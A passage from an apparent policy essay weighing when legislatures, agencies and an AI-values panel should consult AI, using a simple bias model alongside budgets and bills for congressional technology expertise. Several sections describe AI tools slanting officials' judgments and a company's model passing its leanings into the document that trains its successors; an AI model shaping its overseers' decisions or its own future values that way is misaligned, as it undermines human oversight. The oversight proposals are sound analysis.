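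More paperwork could also slow agencies down. Caputo answers that an agency can reuse one audit across thousands of decisions. The proposal fails by Caputo's own test if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the systems' complexity. Auditors also need funding. Caputo suggests combining agencies' internal auditors with outside ones such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027*, a summary of the House spending bill, lists $611.9 million for that office, a cut of $200 million, or about a quarter.

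### Several models

If a is 4 and the models' errors are unrelated, averaging the answers of models from three developers would lower the total to about 4.3, which is better than abstaining. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the total would be about 5.7, which is worse than abstaining. The calculation ignores the extra time it takes to read three answers instead of one.

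An office can learn more from the differences between the models' answers than from their average. If two answers about an incident-reporting rule focus on false alarms and the third focuses on early warning, the official has found a framing to investigate.

### Logs and disclosure

A log of prompts and answers helps only if someone uses it to find problems, because logging doesn't make a chatbot's suggestions less persuasive. Warning people about slant didn't help in the writing experiments either. Caputo suggests random checks on how officials respond to AI recommendations. If each recommendation takes five minutes to review, an official who approves 40 in 20 minutes can't have reviewed them all properly.

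Caputo also suggests watching how often officials reject the tool's advice, but this rate becomes less informative as tools improve. If a tool is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer has about a 60% chance of finding nothing to reject in 50 cases. An inattentive reviewer who approves everything would also reject nothing. Managers could learn more by planting a few errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, as long as they remove any missed errors before anyone acts on them.

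Disclosure can also cover the tools. The American Governance Institute's *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills* asks Congress to keep a public, continuously updated inventory of its technology projects. The institute notes that party organisations, committees and members' offices all build tools that others in Congress don't know about. With an inventory, a member who received a suggestion from the Byrd Bot could have looked up who built it.

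Labelling and logging rules can both backfire. Staff may stop labelling memos as AI-assisted if the label embarrasses them, and logs can expose confidential plans to an attacker or a court. An office should therefore keep detailed records for important decisions and require only a one-line label on routine memos. Vaintrob warns that clumsy safeguards can increase risk when they look reassuring without solving the problem.

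### More staff instead of AI

Hiring people raises r0 without adding any bias from AI. In the example, raising r0 from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the total to 4 points, the same as using AI with a at 2. If work grows in proportion to staff, that takes 20% more people. Matching an AI that added no bias would take 60% more. New staff have their own leanings, but they are unlikely to all lean the same way.

Specialists are hard to hire for AI policy in particular. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that many people who really understand the technology work for the companies with the most at stake, on pay that Congress can't match. In place of in-house experts, Congress gets company-sponsored briefings. In the opinion piece *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) notes that six large technology companies together employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for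 every 1.5 members of Congress. Moran proposes rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent advice on subjects such as acid rain until Congress defunded it in 1995.

A bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill to revive Congress's technology office on 29 October 2026. The office would have 14 days to answer a request from any member or committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. That is fast for a technical study but too slow for an amendment that comes to a vote the next day. A board with members from both parties would approve the office's major studies, and the office would publish them. It could also borrow outside experts, including from industry, for up to a year, with measures against conflicts of interest.

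The bill doesn't specify a budget. The most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. At the House drafting office's cost of roughly $170,000 per person, $6 million would pay for about 35 people. Mark Takano, the bill's lead sponsor, first proposed reviving the office in 2019, and earlier versions did not advance.

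### Training and testing in Congress

Wilson's proposals to the House subcommittee would instead help Congress use AI well.

| Proposal | Cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Capacity and Technology Office | $1,000,000 | Six staff to train members' offices and committees |
| Experimentation fund | $650,000 | Trials in eight support offices |
| Faster approval of tools | $500,000 | More security reviewers, and quicker review for low-risk tools |

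Training could raise r1 considerably. In Pakistan, judges who were given JudgeGPT without the course on it hardly used the tool. Wilson reports that congressional staff say in every training session that they feel behind and don't know what the rules allow. Microsoft delivers the House's institutional training on Copilot, so the new office would also give staff training that doesn't come from the tool's vendor.

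Each office in the experimentation fund would compare at least two platforms to avoid committing to one supplier too early. The staff who do the substantive work would lead the trials. For little extra money, the same trials could measure *a* by having some staff write a recommendation with each platform and others write one without AI.

The House's spending bill for 2027 favours members' offices over shared expertise. It would raise members' office budgets by $50 million, or 6%, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Congressional Research Service would get $3.6 million more, an increase of 2.6%. Members could spend the extra money on policy staff, but also on press secretaries or mail. The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 28 in May after rejecting an amendment to give the Government Accountability Office more money. Neither chamber had voted on it by 30 July,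 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports talk of a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because they want to protect their own committees' powers. A special committee could bring expertise together, but it would also give lobbyists an obvious place to focus their efforts.

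### Limits on advocates

The other rules change how overseers work, but a legislature or agency can also reduce b by setting rules for the people who try to influence it. Lowering b reduces the need for AI. If b falls from 10 to 7, the bias from abstaining drops from 5 points to 3.5, and the break-even value of a drops from 3 to 2.1.

Page limits are the simplest example. They make AI-written arguments less persuasive and let staff examine more submissions, whether or not the staff use AI. But a limit may cut out technical detail, and a well-funded advocate can get around it by having ten allied groups file separately. For US agencies, a strict limit might also require a change in the law.

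Caputo suggests verifying that each comment comes from a real person, and using digital watermarks or AI detection to decide how much weight it deserves. Agencies would still accept AI-assisted comments, partly because AI helps people who find official writing difficult. Caputo grants that the detection methods are at an early stage. An agency could discount an honest person's comment because a detector wrongly flagged it, and a careful lobbyist would edit AI-written text until the detector no longer flagged it.

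A legislature could also require advocates to sign a statement saying who paid for a submission and which alternatives they considered. An official can check those alternatives against a list made beforehand. Advocates will still leave things out, but the signed statement makes an omission easier to prove later.

### A legislative drafting office

An office like the one that drafts bills for the House handles thousands of requests, many of them urgent. Its clients decide the policy, and much of what it checks has a definite answer. Suppose it can properly examine 60% of provisions without AI and 75% with it, and each unexamined provision leaves 10 points of bias (b = 10). Without AI, an average of 4 points remains per provision. If using AI to check cross-references adds half a point per provision (a = 0.5), the average falls to 3, so the office should use it. The two options would leave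 equal bias if a were 1.5.

The most suitable rule is therefore to use AI for searching and checking, and to keep attorneys in charge of operative text. The office's software for comparing bills with existing law already works this way. The office could add a tool that flags undefined terms, missing groups and conflicts with other acts. If a draft uses the word "credit", the tool could flag it, but an attorney should ask the client whether a grant would be better.

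New attorneys should write some clauses alone before they see a tool's version, so they learn to ask such questions. This takes time, so the office could reserve it for training and for bills without a deadline. The $50,000 Wilson requested for the office is enough to compare tools on old bills with known errors, but not to pay for another attorney.

### A panel that writes an AI system's values

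Suppose a panel of eight people writes the document a company uses to train its AI system. They have six months to settle about 40 major questions, such as when the system should refuse a dangerous request or put honesty before kindness. They can discuss every question at length, so r0 might be 0.9, and AI might raise it only to 0.95. With b at 10, the panel should abstain from using AI if each consultation adds more than half a point of bias.

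That is a low threshold, and the panel has particular reasons to expect a to exceed it. The questions have no agreed answers to check the AI against. The obvious model to consult is the company's own, which could pass its leanings on to its successors through the document. A slanted value could affect millions of conversations a day, and the people affected might never know that anyone had chosen it, whereas a bad cross-reference in a statute affects one law and the legislature can correct it.

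The panel should therefore frame the questions, debate them and write its first draft without AI. A separate team could then use models to find contradictions and sentences that a model misreads. The team should give the panel the conflicting passages and examples of the system's behaviour, but not suggest wording. Models from other developers could help find ambiguities, but they may share the same leanings. Outsiders with different views would be more useful for criticising the values themselves.

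Under an AI-free rule, the panel still depends on the company for facts about how the system behaves. A summary from the company's product team may shape members' view of it as much as a chatbot would, so they should be able to choose test cases and read the raw results.

The panel can also protect itself against gradual drift. Before anyone consults a model, the panel's members could write down how they would decide 50 difficult cases and store the answers. After each revision, people who haven't seen those answers would apply the new document to the same cases. Comparing the two sets of answers could reveal a shift in the standard, such as the move from 0 to 3 in the earlier calculation, that tests against the current document would miss. The panel would then have to state its reasons for the change, which might be good ones.

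Caputo's rule about significant updates could also apply here. If a new model applied the unchanged document differently in many of the 50 cases, the company would have to return those cases to the panel, because the values would have changed in practice.

Neither group should apply one rule to all its work. If the drafting office receives a bill on developers' liability for chatbots, its attorneys should be as careful as the panel about asking a developer's model what the bill should cover. Once the panel has settled its values, it can use AI to check the numbering.
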